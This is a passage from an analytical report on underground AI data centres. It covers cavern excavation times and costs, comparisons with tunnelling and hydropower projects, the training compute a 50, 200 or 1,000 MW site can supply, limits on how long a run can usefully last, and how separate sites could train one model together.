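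Moving the transformers to the surface is easy at 50 or 200 MW. At 1,000 MW, doing so would fill the shaft with 33 kV cables, so an operator might prefer to keep the transformers underground in a separate cavern with its own smoke shaft. Insulating them with gas or synthetic ester would reduce the fire risk, since the ester catches fire above 300 °C and mineral oil at about 170 °C. The small transformers beside the racks can use solid resin instead of liquid.

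Cables, plastic parts, electrical faults and any batteries inside the racks would remain. Five minutes of storage in a 132 kW rack is about 11 kWh, so 55 racks would reach the 600 kWh limit for one fire area. Storage for a few seconds or tens of seconds would keep the total much lower. The site would also need emergency power underground, because lights, alarms, radios and smoke fans have to work even if a fire cuts the main cables. A few hundred kilowatt-hours of storage in one small, sealed room could run the lights, alarms and radios for hours, but a protected second cable from the surface would be better for the fans.

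## How long the excavation takes

Critics of underground data centres say that digging makes them slow to build and expand. The delay matters because the largest clusters keep growing. Epoch AI projects that a single surface site will reach 2,263 MW by 2028, so a 1,000 MW cavern system begun today might be much smaller than the largest clusters when it opens.

### How much rock has to come out

The eleven halls of the 1,000 MW layout have a combined volume of 1.65 million cubic metres. Access tunnels, shafts and plant rooms require further excavation. They added 49% to the volume of the main cavern at Hyper-Kamiokande, based on figures from Asaoka and colleagues, and about 26% to the volume of the three halls at DUNE. Allowing 40% for these spaces brings the total to 2.3 million cubic metres.

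| Facility power | 1,000 MW | 200 MW | 50 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume of the halls | 1.65 million m³ | 450,000 m³ | 80,000 m³ |
| With 40% for tunnels and plant rooms | 2.3 million m³ | 630,000 m³ | 110,000 m³ |
| Mass of rock | 6.1 million t | 1.7 million t | 300,000 t |
| Volume once broken | 3.5 million m³ | 950,000 m³ | 170,000 m³ |
| Loads for a 30-tonne lorry | 204,000 | 56,000 | 9,900 |

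Broken rock takes up roughly 50% more space than solid rock because of the gaps between the pieces. In a heap 10 m high, the rock from the largest site would cover 35 hectares. Builders can often use the rock instead of heaping it. At Hyper-Kamiokande, they sent it away for use in embankments and concrete.

The 40% allowance is too small for a 50 MW hall deep under flat ground. A 3 km ramp with a cross-section of 40 square metres would add 120,000 cubic metres, which is more than the hall itself. In a hillside, the same hall might need only a few hundred metres of tunnel.

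### From the first borehole to the last bench

Work starts with a survey, which took most of a year at Hyper-Kamiokande. Geologists there drilled 725 m of boreholes, and crews dug 96 m of small exploratory tunnels. Crews then tunnel towards the cavern site by repeating a cycle in which they drill holes in the rock face, fill them with explosive, blast, clear the rubble, knock down loose pieces, spray concrete and install bolts. Each cycle at Hyper-Kamiokande advanced the tunnel by 3 to 4 m. At that rate, a 3 km ramp would take about 860 blasts, or 28 months at one a day and 14 months at two. Extra crews can't speed this up much, since a tunnel driven from one end has only one face.

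Crews dig the hall itself from the top down. They first drive a tunnel along the roof, called the top heading, and widen it to the full span. They secure the roof while they can still reach it easily. Then they remove the rock below in horizontal slices, or benches. Finally, they install the drainage, lining, floors, pipes and cables.

Excavation is slowest at the roof. Hyper-Kamiokande's dome took 11 months, although it accounted for only about 48,000 of the cavern's 321,000 cubic metres. The cylinder beneath it took 22 months, an average of 12,400 cubic metres a month compared with 4,400 for the dome. The top heading of a data hall 20 m high might make up more than a third of the hall's volume, compared with 15% for the dome, which would lower the average digging rate. However, a plain arched roof 25 m wide should be easier to dig than a dome 69 m across.

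Several steps can overlap. According to the University of Tokyo's *Excavation of the Colossal Cavern for Hyper-Kamiokande Completed* (2025), engineers designed the cavern while crews were still digging the tunnels to it. Later, some workers supported the outer wall while others blasted the middle, and they timed the blasts for shift changes so that nobody had to stop work. Rubble fell down a 3.4 m shaft in the centre to lorries at the bottom. The work still finished about six months late, after the wall needed more reinforcement than expected.

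A site with many halls allows more of the work to overlap. Electricians can fit out one excavated hall while crews blast another, as long as the charges are small enough not to disturb the first.

### What four projects achieved

| Project | Excavated volume | Time | Average per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUNE, South Dakota | 242,000 m³ | 34 months | 7,100 m³ |
| Hyper-Kamiokande, Japan | 479,000 m³ | 51 months | 9,400 m³ |
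| Jurong oil-storage caverns, Singapore | 3 million m³ | 9 years | 28,000 m³ |
| Sha Tin sewage-works caverns, Hong Kong | 2.3 million m³ | 4.5 to 5.5 years, expected | 35,000 to 43,000 m³ |

DUNE shows how working through a deep mine shaft can lengthen the schedule. *The Sanford Underground Research Facility* (2022) estimated that excavation would take about three years from April 2021, and the crews met that target. But work began in early 2019, according to Fermilab's *Largest neutrino experiment in the US wins Project of the Year Award*, because the old gold mine's shaft and rock-handling machinery had to be restored first. Fermilab reports that workers then had to take heavy machines apart and lower them in pieces. They also bored a quarter-mile ventilation shaft before the main excavation, according to Sanford Lab.

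A shaft also limits how fast rock can be removed. *Proposal for an Experimental Program in Neutrino Physics and Proton Decay*, an earlier plan for the same mine, lists a hoisting capacity of 750,000 tons (680,000 tonnes) a year for each of the mine's two main shaft systems. At that rate, hoisting the rock from a 1,000 MW site through one shaft would take nine years. Lorries on a ramp or in a level tunnel avoid this limit.

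The Sha Tin caverns are the best comparison for the largest cluster because they have the same total volume. According to the Hong Kong Legislative Council's *Relocation of Sha Tin Sewage Treatment Works to caverns* (2024), site preparation and the main access tunnel took from February 2019 to April 2022. Work on the caverns started in July 2021, before the tunnel was complete, and the government expected to finish most of it in 2026, about seven years after site work began.

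The original plan was faster. A 2016 programme from Hong Kong's Environmental Protection Department allowed two and a half years for digging the caverns, starting in June 2020, and scheduled the lining to be finished by September 2024. If the planned volume was also 2.3 million cubic metres, the plan required removing about 76,000 cubic metres a month, roughly twice the rate implied by the later dates. The equipment will also arrive later than planned. The government aimed to open the plant in 2029, while SUEZ (2026), one of its suppliers, gives 2030.

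Preparation can take as long as digging. The Development Bureau's *Proposed creation of one permanent post of Chief Engineer* (2020) puts the whole Sha Tin project at about 20 years, from a feasibility study in 2012 to the clearance of the old site in 2031, and says cavern projects generally take more than ten years. Public consultation, environmental approval and four rounds of funding account for some of that time. A government that needed the space quickly could shorten these steps, but it would be unwise to skip the geological survey.

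Jurong took six years to plan and nine to build, according to JTC, the Singapore agency responsible for it. The first two caverns opened in 2014, three years before the last three were ready, so an operator doesn't have to wait for the whole complex. Amberg Engineering, which checked the design, reports that 3 million cubic metres were excavated to create 1.47 million cubic metres of storage. Part of the difference is space for galleries that keep water pressure around the oil, and a data centre wouldn't need those galleries.

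Hydropower schemes give only a loose upper limit on excavation time. Dinorwig took about ten years to build, from 1974 to 1984, but that included reservoir works and long water tunnels. One powerhouse at Baihetan has a volume of about 1.3 million cubic metres if its cross-section is treated as a rectangle, which is more than half of what the 1,000 MW site needs.

### How long each size would take

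| Facility power | 1,000 MW | 200 MW | 50 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| All excavation at DUNE's average rate | 27 years | 7.4 years | 16 months |
| All excavation at Hyper-Kamiokande's average rate | 20 years | 5.6 years | 12 months |
| Access tunnels, then a separate crew in every hall | About 3 years | About 3 years | Just over a year |

The first two rows are far too pessimistic for 1,000 MW. DUNE sent all its rock up one shaft and planned for a workforce of 110 to 120, and most of the rock at Hyper-Kamiokande came from a single cavern. With eleven halls, eleven crews could dig at the same time.

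The last row uses Hyper-Kamiokande's separate rates for the roof and the benches, which give about 20 months for a 300 m hall. For the two larger sites, it also includes 18 months of access tunnelling, the time between the first tunnel and the start of the dome at Hyper-Kamiokande. The three-hall and eleven-hall sites take equally long because each hall has its own crew. The 50 MW estimate assumes a hillside site and three months of tunnelling.

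At 1,000 MW this means removing about 80,000 cubic metres a month from the halls alone, close to the rate in Hong Kong's 2016 plan and twice the rate it now expects. A loaded lorry would have to leave every six minutes, day and night. Large metal mines move far more rock, but their ceilings don't have to be suitable for a data hall. Three years is therefore about the fastest a builder could hope for, and seven years, as at Sha Tin, is a safer expectation. For 200 MW, three to five and a half years seems reasonable.

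Excavating a 50 MW hall might take one to three years, with the slowest cases being those reached by a long ramp or an old shaft. *The Sanford Underground Research Facility* estimates two and a half years for another cavern in the DUNE mine, up to 100 m long, 20 m wide and 24 m high, including moving equipment in and out. That cavern would have only about 60% of the volume of the 50 MW hall.

All these times end with an excavated hall. Lining and fitting out the last one would probably add another six to twelve months.

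### A surface hall in six months

Building on the surface can be much faster than excavating, as Lake Mariner shows. Computer Weekly reports that the first structural steel went up there in January and that the first hall was due to start operating by July. About 1,600 people work on the site in two shifts, and a new hall follows every three to four weeks. At Hyper-Kamiokande, the crew took six months to remove about 74,000 cubic metres of rock, half the volume of one data hall, from the cylinder.

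However, this comparison favors the surface site, because TeraWulf built on the land of an old coal-fired power station that already had grid connections. Song and colleagues estimate that a new site would need 5 to 10 years of grid work. Crews could dig the caverns during that time, so the excavation might delay the cluster little or not at all. It would cause a serious delay mainly where power is already available or where the operator generates its own.

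### Old mines as a shortcut

Using an existing mine could avoid most of the digging. The former limestone mine in Missouri where smoke trapped workers in 2018 covers 236 acres (96 hectares). If three quarters of that is open and the ceiling is 4 m high, the mine has 2.9 million cubic metres of open space, more than the 1,000 MW excavation. Large salt mines can have as much room, often with higher ceilings.

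The repairs look manageable in a good limestone mine. Supporting 161,000 square metres of roof with bolts 2.3 m apart takes about 30,000 bolts. If one machine installs 60 a day, ten machines would finish in less than two months. Lowering the floor by a metre across the same area would produce 161,000 cubic metres of rock, 7% of the volume of a complete new excavation. A conversion could plausibly take one to two years, and the schedule would depend more on installing pipes, electrical rooms and smoke shafts than on the rock work.

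Few mines are that convenient. Irregular pillars interrupt the rows of racks and lengthen the cables, and a single-storey layout is already more spread out than two-storey caverns. Many abandoned mines have filled with water. Pumping out 2 million cubic metres at 100 litres a second takes nearly eight months, and the pumps have to keep running afterwards if groundwater flows in. The water may also have weakened the pillars.

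Salt slowly flows under pressure, so rooms in deep salt mines shrink over the years, and heat speeds this up. An operator would have to keep the walls cool and expect to trim the rock and adjust the floors occasionally. Salt is usually dry, but leaking water would dissolve it.

DUNE shows that shafts and machinery can need expensive work before excavation begins. Sanford Lab's *LBNF/DUNE pre-excavation work continues above and below ground* describes renewing equipment that the gold miners had left behind, and the preparatory phase cost as much as the excavation contract. But much of that money went into moving 800,000 tons of rock, which the owner of a ready-made hall wouldn't have to do.

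An old mine can also help with excavating a new cavern. Geologists at Hyper-Kamiokande started their exploratory tunnels from existing mine tunnels. Asaoka and colleagues think the mine tunnels had probably drained the rock, since hardly any water entered during excavation. Digging new halls beside an old mine may be better than putting racks in the mine itself.

### Digging costs less than the computers

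*Fermi Long Baseline Neutrino Facility (LBNF) Far Site Conventional Facilities (FSCF) Project* (Neidballa, 2023) puts DUNE's excavation contract at $204 million, or about $840 per cubic metre. Preparation and construction management cost another $205 million, which brings the total to about $1,690 per cubic metre. Buildings and infrastructure add $150 million.

Sha Tin's caverns have a budget of HK$14.1 billion (US$1.8 billion), or about US$785 per cubic metre. The caverns alone should cost less, because the Drainage Services Department's *Relocation of Sha Tin Sewage Treatment Works to Caverns* shows that the budget also covers pumping stations and 4.6 km of sewage mains. The access tunnel stage appears to have cost much less than planned. The Hong Kong Treasury records HK$1.03 billion spent by March 2025, out of HK$2.08 billion approved. Amberg Engineering's estimate for Jurong, S$950 million,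 is only about US$240 per cubic metre, at older prices.

| Cost basis | Excavation for 1,000 MW |
|---|---|
| Jurong estimate | $0.6 billion |
| Sha Tin cavern budget | $1.8 billion |
| DUNE excavation contract | $1.9 billion |
| DUNE with preparation | $3.9 billion |

The racks cost far more than the excavation. NVIDIA doesn't publish a price, but market estimates for a current rack are around $3 to 4 million, or $17 to 25 billion for 5,500 to 6,300 racks. Computer Weekly gives a capital cost of $10 million per megawatt at Lake Mariner, which would come to about $10 billion for 1,000 MW. That probably covers the buildings, power and cooling but not the accelerators. An excavation bill of $2 billion would be roughly 7% of the total, and $3.9 billion would be 10 to 15%.

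Time is a tighter limit than money. An operator who can afford the racks can also afford the cavern and more crews, but extra spending does little to speed up the survey or the first tunnel. The operator can delay buying the racks until the halls are nearly ready, so the most expensive equipment doesn't sit idle during the digging.

### A cavern outlives its chips

Waiting to buy chips also means that a slow excavation doesn't leave the site with old ones. When tunnelling began at Hyper-Kamiokande in May 2021, the H100 had not been released. By the time the cavern was complete, GB200 racks were in use. If computing per watt keeps improving by a factor of 1.6 a year, as in the trend Scher and Thiergart cite, a 1,000 MW site that opens in five years would do about ten times as much arithmetic as one built today with the same power. Surface sites opening that year would have the same chips,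 though, and perhaps more power.

Engineers risk designing the halls around racks that are obsolete by the time the site opens. NVIDIA plans 600 kW racks for 2027. A well-built cavern can last 50 years or more, while operators might replace the computers every four to six. The design should therefore fix as little as possible. The excavation and the main pipes depend on total power and heat, which stay the same if 1,400 high-power racks replace 6,300 lower-power ones. Coolant units, switchboards and the last stretch of pipe depend on the type of rack, so they should be easy to remove. Leaving space for 800-volt direct-current equipment would be sensible even if the first racks don't use it.

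Coolant temperature may change too. Main pipes sized for racks that warm the water by 10 K would have spare capacity if later racks allowed a larger rise. Future racks that need colder water would be harder to accommodate, because adding chillers would require more electricity and more room for machinery.

An operator would most likely want to upgrade the site's power. Denser racks could fit 2,000 MW into the same halls, but removing twice the heat takes twice the water, which at the same flow speed requires pipes 4.5 m across instead of 3.2 m. The upgrade also needs new cables and a heat sink large enough for the full load. Digging wider service tunnels at the start costs little extra, whereas widening them later would mean blasting beside a running cluster.

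The access route has to stay clear of pipes and cable trays so that crews can replace racks. Each hall holds about 570 racks at today's density. At ten racks a day, crews could replace them in two months while the other ten halls kept working.

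## If the run is smaller or slower

A 50 MW site is quicker to excavate than a 1,000 MW one and needs a twentieth of the power and cooling water, but the same training run on the same kind of chip takes 20 times as long.

### Power, time and total computation

The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations it takes, measured in FLOP:

FLOP = accelerators × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

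Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful training. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other.

NVIDIA lists a GB200 rack at 360 petaFLOP (360 × 10^15 FLOP) per second in 16-bit arithmetic, a standard format for training. That speed depends on skipping zeros, which ordinary training can't do, so the usable peak is half as high. For 8-bit arithmetic, NVIDIA publishes both speeds, 720 petaFLOP per second with skipping and 360 without. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72* gives the usable 16-bit peak as 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP per second for each accelerator. At 40% utilisation, each accelerator does 10^15 useful FLOP per second, so the 450,000 accelerators in the 1,000 MW case do about 3.9 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days.

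| Facility power | 1,000 MW | 200 MW | 50 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful FLOP per day | 3.9 × 10^25 | 7.8 × 10^24 | 1.9 × 10^24 |
| Time for 4 × 10^27 FLOP | 100 days | 500 days | 2,000 days |
| Time for 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 13 days | 64 days | 256 days |
| Time for 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 13 hours | 2.7 days | 11 days |
| Computing power in H100-equivalents | 1.1 million | 230,000 | 57,000 |

The result depends somewhat on how much power each accelerator needs. In its reference design for large GB200 clusters, NVIDIA (2025) allows 1.2 MW for eight racks, or 2.1 kW per accelerator. That would reduce the 100-day total at 1,000 MW to 3.5 × 10^27 FLOP. SemiAnalysis's figure of 1.87 kW, which includes a share of the cooling, would raise the total to 4.6 × 10^27 FLOP.

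Utilisation matters more. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15–35% utilisation for the main stage of training on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links. At 15%, a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would take 171 days at 200 MW instead of 64. Switching to 8-bit arithmetic could nearly halve the time, if the model trains equally well and utilisation doesn't fall.

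Developers also train models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training software adjusts it based on the results. The chips spend much of this stage generating answers, and they run less efficiently while doing so. Denain and Wu give a utilisation of 5–20% in their main text but 1–10% in their appendix. If half of the 5 × 10^26 FLOP were reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation, the 200 MW site would need 160 days.

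The last row of the table is also relevant to the treaty researchers' case. With GB200 chips, 100,000 H100-equivalents would need about 87 MW of facility power, well below the 150 to 200 MW that Teague and colleagues assumed.

### The largest run with a published estimate

The figure of 5 × 10^26 FLOP is Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. In September 2026, Epoch still listed Grok 4's training run as the largest known. The 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP in the table is Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. A 50 MW site could complete a run the size of GPT-4's in less than two weeks and one the size of Grok 4's in about eight and a half months.

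No public estimate of training computation appears to exist for the closed models of 2026. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* compares the capabilities of GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol but gives no training computation for them. Companies rarely disclose how many chips they used or for how long. Epoch sometimes estimates the computation from a model's test scores instead, but when it checked this method on models with known totals, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

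According to Epoch AI, the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that rate continued from Grok 4, the largest run of late 2026 would use around 4 × 10^27 FLOP, equivalent to 100 days at 1,000 MW. This estimate is rough because the growth is uneven. OpenAI used less computation to train GPT-5 than it did to train GPT-4.5, and Epoch AI notes that training runs grew more slowly while companies kept building data centres.

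### Failures and ageing chips

A slower run on fewer chips would lose a smaller share of its time to hardware failures. A fixed amount of computation takes the same total chip time on any number of chips, so at the rate Meta recorded for Llama 3, a run of 4 × 10^27 FLOP would have about 21,000 interruptions at any of the three sizes. If each one stopped the whole cluster for three minutes, the 1,000 MW site would lose about 30% of its time and the 50 MW site about 2%, because an interruption at the large site idles 20 times as many chips.

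A slow run has to keep old equipment working. After 2,000 days the first chips would be five and a half years old, about as long as operators might keep them anyway, and spare parts might be hard to find. Frontier developers switch to newer chips sooner. In its analysis of chip lifespans, Epoch AI assumes that they will train no more frontier models on NVIDIA's A100, which came out in 2020.

Mistakes can also waste more time. If the operator discovers after 300 days that a bug has spoiled the model, they may have to go back to an old saved copy or start again.

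### The longest worthwhile run

A developer who starts later can use better chips and better methods, and may finish first. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, turned this into a simple model. Suppose a developer has a fixed budget and a deadline T, and buys chips at the start of the run, S. If the computing power available for each dollar grows at a continuous rate g, then

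total computation = initial rate × e^(g × S) × (T − S)

Starting later gives a run better chips but less time to use them. The two effects balance when the run lasts 1/g years. Any longer run would have achieved more by starting later.

| What improves while the developer waits | Longest worthwhile run |
|---|---|
| Chips | 3.6 years |
| Chips and methods | 1.2 years |
| Chips and budgets | 9.1 months |
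| Chips, methods and budgets | 6.5 months |
| The same, but the developer can add new chips during the run | 10.2 months |

Sevilla and colleagues' headline limit of 14–15 months comes from the second row. It assumes that better methods reduced the computation needed by a factor of about 1.7 a year, a rate measured on image-recognition models before most of the progress in language models. They suspected that this rate was too slow, which would make the limit too long.

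Epoch AI's newer analysis (2025) uses the same model, with methods improving by a factor of 3 a year and the computing power a dollar buys growing by a factor of 1.35 a year. The limit on run length is then 1 / (ln 3 + ln 1.35) = 0.715 years, or 8.6 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. Runs are getting about 1.4 times longer each year and should reach the limit around May 2027, but could do so as early as August 2025 or as late as September 2029.

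A 50 MW site could do about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 8.6 months, almost exactly the estimate for Grok 4. A 200 MW site could do 2 × 10^27 in the same time. The 500-day run at 200 MW would last longer than the upper end of Epoch's range, and the 2,000-day run at 50 MW would last far longer.

*Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes the reasoning behind the limit. It finds that past runs were shorter than all but the lowest of the older limits, but that the data do not support the model's account of how researchers choose a run's length. In a reply, an Epoch researcher defends the argument as an upper bound and agrees that other considerations matter. This position seems reasonable, since the limit applies to developers who compete and can choose when to start. Nothing physical prevents a government from running its computers for longer.

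### How quickly a fixed capability needs less power

The model of run length also shows how the site needed for a particular capability shrinks over time. Epoch's range for gains from better methods is wide, from a factor of 2 to 6 a year. Computing power per watt grows more slowly. Scher and Thiergart cite a factor of 1.6 a year, but OpenAI's gains appear to be smaller. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI used 0.2 GW for 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 and 1.9 GW for 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Its computing power per watt therefore grew by a factor of about 1.3 a year, although the power figures are rounded and the average includes old chips.

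Progress in chips is also uneven. NVIDIA lists the same 16-bit and 8-bit speeds for the GB300 rack as for the GB200. It advertises that the GB200 delivers 25 times the performance of air-cooled H100s at the same power, but that figure is for running finished models under particular conditions, so it is weak evidence about training performance.

A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days needs 128 MW with GB200 chips. The power needed to reach the same capability later would fall as follows:

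| Yearly improvement | At the start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods 2×, chips 1.3× | 128 MW | 49 MW | 19 MW |
| Methods 3×, chips 1.3× | 128 MW | 33 MW | 8 MW |
| Methods 6×, chips 1.6× | 128 MW | 13 MW | 1.4 MW |

The last row combines two optimistic rates and is probably too fast. All three rows also hold only if the operator can buy the newest chips and learn the best methods, including some that companies keep secret. Still, even at the slowest rate, the run would need less than 50 MW after a year, which is about the shortest time it would take to excavate a hall of that size.

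Waiting can even make a run finish sooner. An operator with 50 MW would need five and a half years to do the equivalent of 4 × 10^27 FLOP if the run started now. At the middle rates, an operator who waited 18 months and then bought new chips could do the run in less than nine months, finishing about 2.2 years from now. Excavation would fill much of the wait, so a small underground site may lose little time compared with a surface site that starts a long run immediately.

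### Keeping up with the frontier

Matching the best models each year is much harder than reaching a fixed capability. If training computation keeps growing fivefold a year while chips improve 1.3 times and runs lengthen 1.4 times, power has to grow 2.7 times a year. Once runs stop getting longer, power has to grow 3.8 times a year. A cavern site with fixed cables, pipes and heat sink could not expand that quickly, even if the operator replaced all the chips every year.

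The largest surface sites are growing at a similar pace. Epoch AI (2026) finds that the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3 times a year. It put the record at 1.5 million H100-equivalents by 5 November 2026, about a third more than the 1,000 MW reference case. The largest site can't grow at this rate forever, because the total computing power of new AI chips is growing only 2.5 times a year. But even if growth slowed a lot, the largest surface site would probably have far more computing power than the underground one by the time a seven-year excavation was finished.

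Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, further weaken the case for a slow run. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the best of them was six to seven months behind closed models in cyber capabilities, and it expects most frontier capabilities to become widely available within a year. A 500-day run aimed at today's frontier might produce a model no better than one the operator could download. A slow run would make more sense if developers stopped publishing strong models, or if the operator needed a capability that developers had left out of the published ones.

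### One run or a whole research programme

All these figures cover one final training run, the one that produces the finished model. Developers use much more computing power to find out how to train it. Denain and Wu compared the cost of final runs with total spending on computing for research and development at three companies:

| Company | Period of spending | Research and development computing | Share spent on final runs |
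|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The rest went on experiments, synthetic training data, and unreleased models. These are shares of spending, and final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation, because experiments leave chips idle more often. The estimates for the two Chinese companies also depend on assumed prices and utilisation. MiniMax's share falls to about 12% without its video models.

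Spread over a year, a final run the size of Grok 4's would need about 35 MW. If that run accounted for 22.6% of the programme's computing, the whole programme would need 155 MW for that year, and at 9.6% it would need 365 MW. A 50 MW site could complete the final run within a year, but not the whole programme.

A latecomer might need fewer experiments. Denain and Wu suggest that it can learn from publications and rumours or train on the output of leading models. Anthropic says MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for such training. MiniMax's high share for final runs fits that explanation, but Z.ai's low share doesn't. Scarce computing power can also encourage new ideas, and Epoch AI credits the Chinese company DeepSeek with several efficient training methods. In the same analysis, Epoch AI warns that testing whether a method works at large scale usually takes a lot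 of computing power.

Skipping the tests would be particularly risky before a slow run. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas said developers want to be sure they have the right algorithm before committing to a long run. The article also reports that xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet testers did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals. An operator who matched Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP but used poor methods could end up with a much weaker model.

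Epoch estimates that OpenAI split its computing in 2025 about evenly between research and serving around a billion people. A government that wanted a model for a few thousand officials would need far less computing to serve them. It could also serve them from ordinary data centres and run most of the smaller experiments there, leaving the cavern free for the final run.

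## If the run is spread across many caverns

An operator could split 1,000 MW of computing across twenty 50 MW sites, each of which would be about as hard to build as the smallest reference case. All the accelerators would still have to train the same model, so the operator would also have to engineer the links between the sites.

### Caverns in one mountain

The eleven halls of the 1,000 MW layout are already separate caverns, but the longest route between them is under 900 m. The operator can run as many fibres through the cross-tunnels as the switches can use, so the training software can treat the halls as one cluster. It can also do this for sites a little further apart. Bye gives 20 miles (32 km) as the limit for a single cluster, and a signal in glass fibre covers that distance in about 0.16 milliseconds.

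Caverns in one mountain usually share a river, a grid connection and an access road, so splitting the run among them does little to make cooling or power supply easier. The sites would have to be far enough apart to use different rivers and different parts of the grid, which usually means tens or hundreds of kilometres.

### Twenty sites of 50 MW

Each 50 MW site needs about 1.2 cubic metres of cooling water a second if the water warms by 10 K. A river that falls to 5 cubic metres a second in dry months could absorb that heat and warm by 2.4 K. For the same rise, a single 1,000 MW site would need a river that never falls below 100 cubic metres a second, and far fewer rivers are that large. The computers at each site would fill roughly half of one two-storey cavern. Sound rock for one short hall is also easier to find than a sound block 575 m wide.

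Smaller sites are easier to connect to the grid. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, published in October 2025, reports that US grid operators take over 55 months to process connection requests of 200 MW or more. It also cites an estimate that the existing US grid could supply another 76 GW to data centres if they reduced their power use for 22 hours a year. Each site would also have smaller power swings. A 470 MW drop in demand would become 20 drops of about 24 MW, although these would still add up if the sites shared a grid and trained in step.

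Smoke from one site can't reach another, so a fire would stop at most a twentieth of the computing. Excavation could also finish sooner if the operator can find 20 crews to work at the same time, since a 50 MW hall might take one to three years, compared with three to seven for the largest layout.

Access takes the most digging to duplicate. Twenty hillside sites together would need about 2.2 million cubic metres of excavation, almost the same as one large site. But if each hall were 300 m under flat ground, the 20 ramps would add about 2.4 million cubic metres, roughly doubling the total. Every site also needs its own geological survey, substation, water intake, smoke shafts and emergency power.

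Staff are harder to share as well. Teague and colleagues stress that a training network needs continual hands-on work. Each 50 MW site would have an interruption about every two hours at the failure rate Meta recorded for Llama 3. Filling one post around the clock takes roughly five people. If each site needed four technicians on duty, the operator would need about 400 technicians across the 20 sites, plus guards and plant operators.

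Many small sites similarly need more spare parts in total than one large site. Suppose an average of 100 parts of one kind fail across the whole cluster between deliveries. If failures are random, a single site with 120 spares will rarely run out. Each of 20 small sites would average five failures but need about ten spares to be equally safe, or 200 in total. Regularly moving spares between sites could reduce this stock.

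### How separate sites train one model

The simplest way to divide a run is data-parallel training, in which every site holds a complete copy of the model. In each training step, each site processes a different share of the data and calculates how the model's parameters, the numbers it learns, should change. The sites average these proposed changes, called gradients, and apply the same update, so their copies stay identical. The result is essentially the same as if one building had processed all the data.

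Inside each site, operators also split the model among accelerators. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) explain that developers put the heaviest traffic on the fastest links. They keep the pieces of a single matrix calculation within a group of closely connected accelerators, but can place different layers further apart. Data-parallel training needs only one exchange per step, so it is the natural choice between sites.

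In an efficient exchange, known as a ring all-reduce, the amount of data that each of n sites sends is

data sent = 2 × (n − 1)/n × parameters × bytes per parameter

For 20 sites and a model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each, each site sends 3.8 terabytes, or about 4, and receives the same amount. If the exchange is spread over a ten-second step, each site's connection has to carry about 3.2 terabits a second in each direction.

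Ten seconds is a realistic length for a training step on a cluster of this size. A run of 4 × 10^27 FLOP on such a model would process about 670 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, if every parameter were used for every token. Each step processes one batch, and increasing the batch size beyond a certain point helps very little. Scaling down Epoch AI's estimate of that point gives a batch of roughly 640 million tokens, which the 1,000 MW cluster could process in 8.5 seconds.

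An operator with dedicated fibre could easily handle this traffic. A single pair of fibres can carry 64 channels of 800 gigabits a second, or 51 terabits a second each way. With one pair between each site and its neighbours in the ring, the exchange would take about 0.3 seconds. Even if all computing stopped during each exchange, the run would take only about 3% longer. At Epoch's figure of $53,000 per kilometre for burying fibre, a 1,000 km ring would cost around $53 million before switches and amplifiers, compared with $17 billion or more for the racks.

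An ordinary business connection is far too slow. At 10 gigabits a second, sending 4 terabytes would take 53 minutes, more than 300 times as long as the step.

### Why bandwidth matters more than delay

A signal in fibre takes about 5 microseconds per kilometre, so it covers 500 km in 2.5 milliseconds, a negligible part of a ten-second step. Bandwidth matters more because the sites have to send terabytes of data.

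Delay would matter if an operator split individual matrix calculations between distant sites. A model with 100 layers might need 400 exchanges for each small portion of a batch, with the accelerators waiting for every one. Over 500 km, the delay alone would add a second per portion, and each training step contains many portions. This traffic has to stay within one site, and preferably within one rack.

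### A 10 GW run on paper

In a 2025 study, Epoch AI tested the same reasoning on a much larger example, a hypothetical 10 GW run across 23 sites near existing gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity. A 4,800 km fibre ring connects the sites. The model has 72 trillion parameters and uses 4 trillion of them for each token. Training takes 5 × 10^28 FLOP over 100 days.

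Each step takes about five seconds, and Epoch allows at most 250 milliseconds of that for synchronisation. The signal delay around the ring takes up 24 milliseconds, and sending the gradients in the remaining time requires a bandwidth of 6 petabits a second between neighbouring sites, 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. This is far more than in the 20-site example because the model is 72 times as large and the exchange has to finish in about a fifth of a second instead of ten seconds.

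Epoch still finds the network affordable. It would need about 120 fibre pairs and cost around $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. The run would take at most five days longer than it would in one place.

The study's calculations show that ordinary data-parallel training can work across long distances without any new algorithm, provided the operator can lay or lease the fibre. However, nobody has trained a model this way at anything like the study's scale, and its sites are at least six times as large as the 50 MW ones. Epoch mentions practical drawbacks, including extra points of failure, more complicated software and permits from many authorities. A future training method that needs more communication might work only in a single large cluster.

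### Synchronising less often

An operator without dedicated fibre can reduce the traffic by letting each site train alone for many steps before synchronising. The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication. In *DiLoCo*, Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) tested it with eight separate groups of accelerators and reported that it performed as well as fully synchronised training with 500 times less communication.

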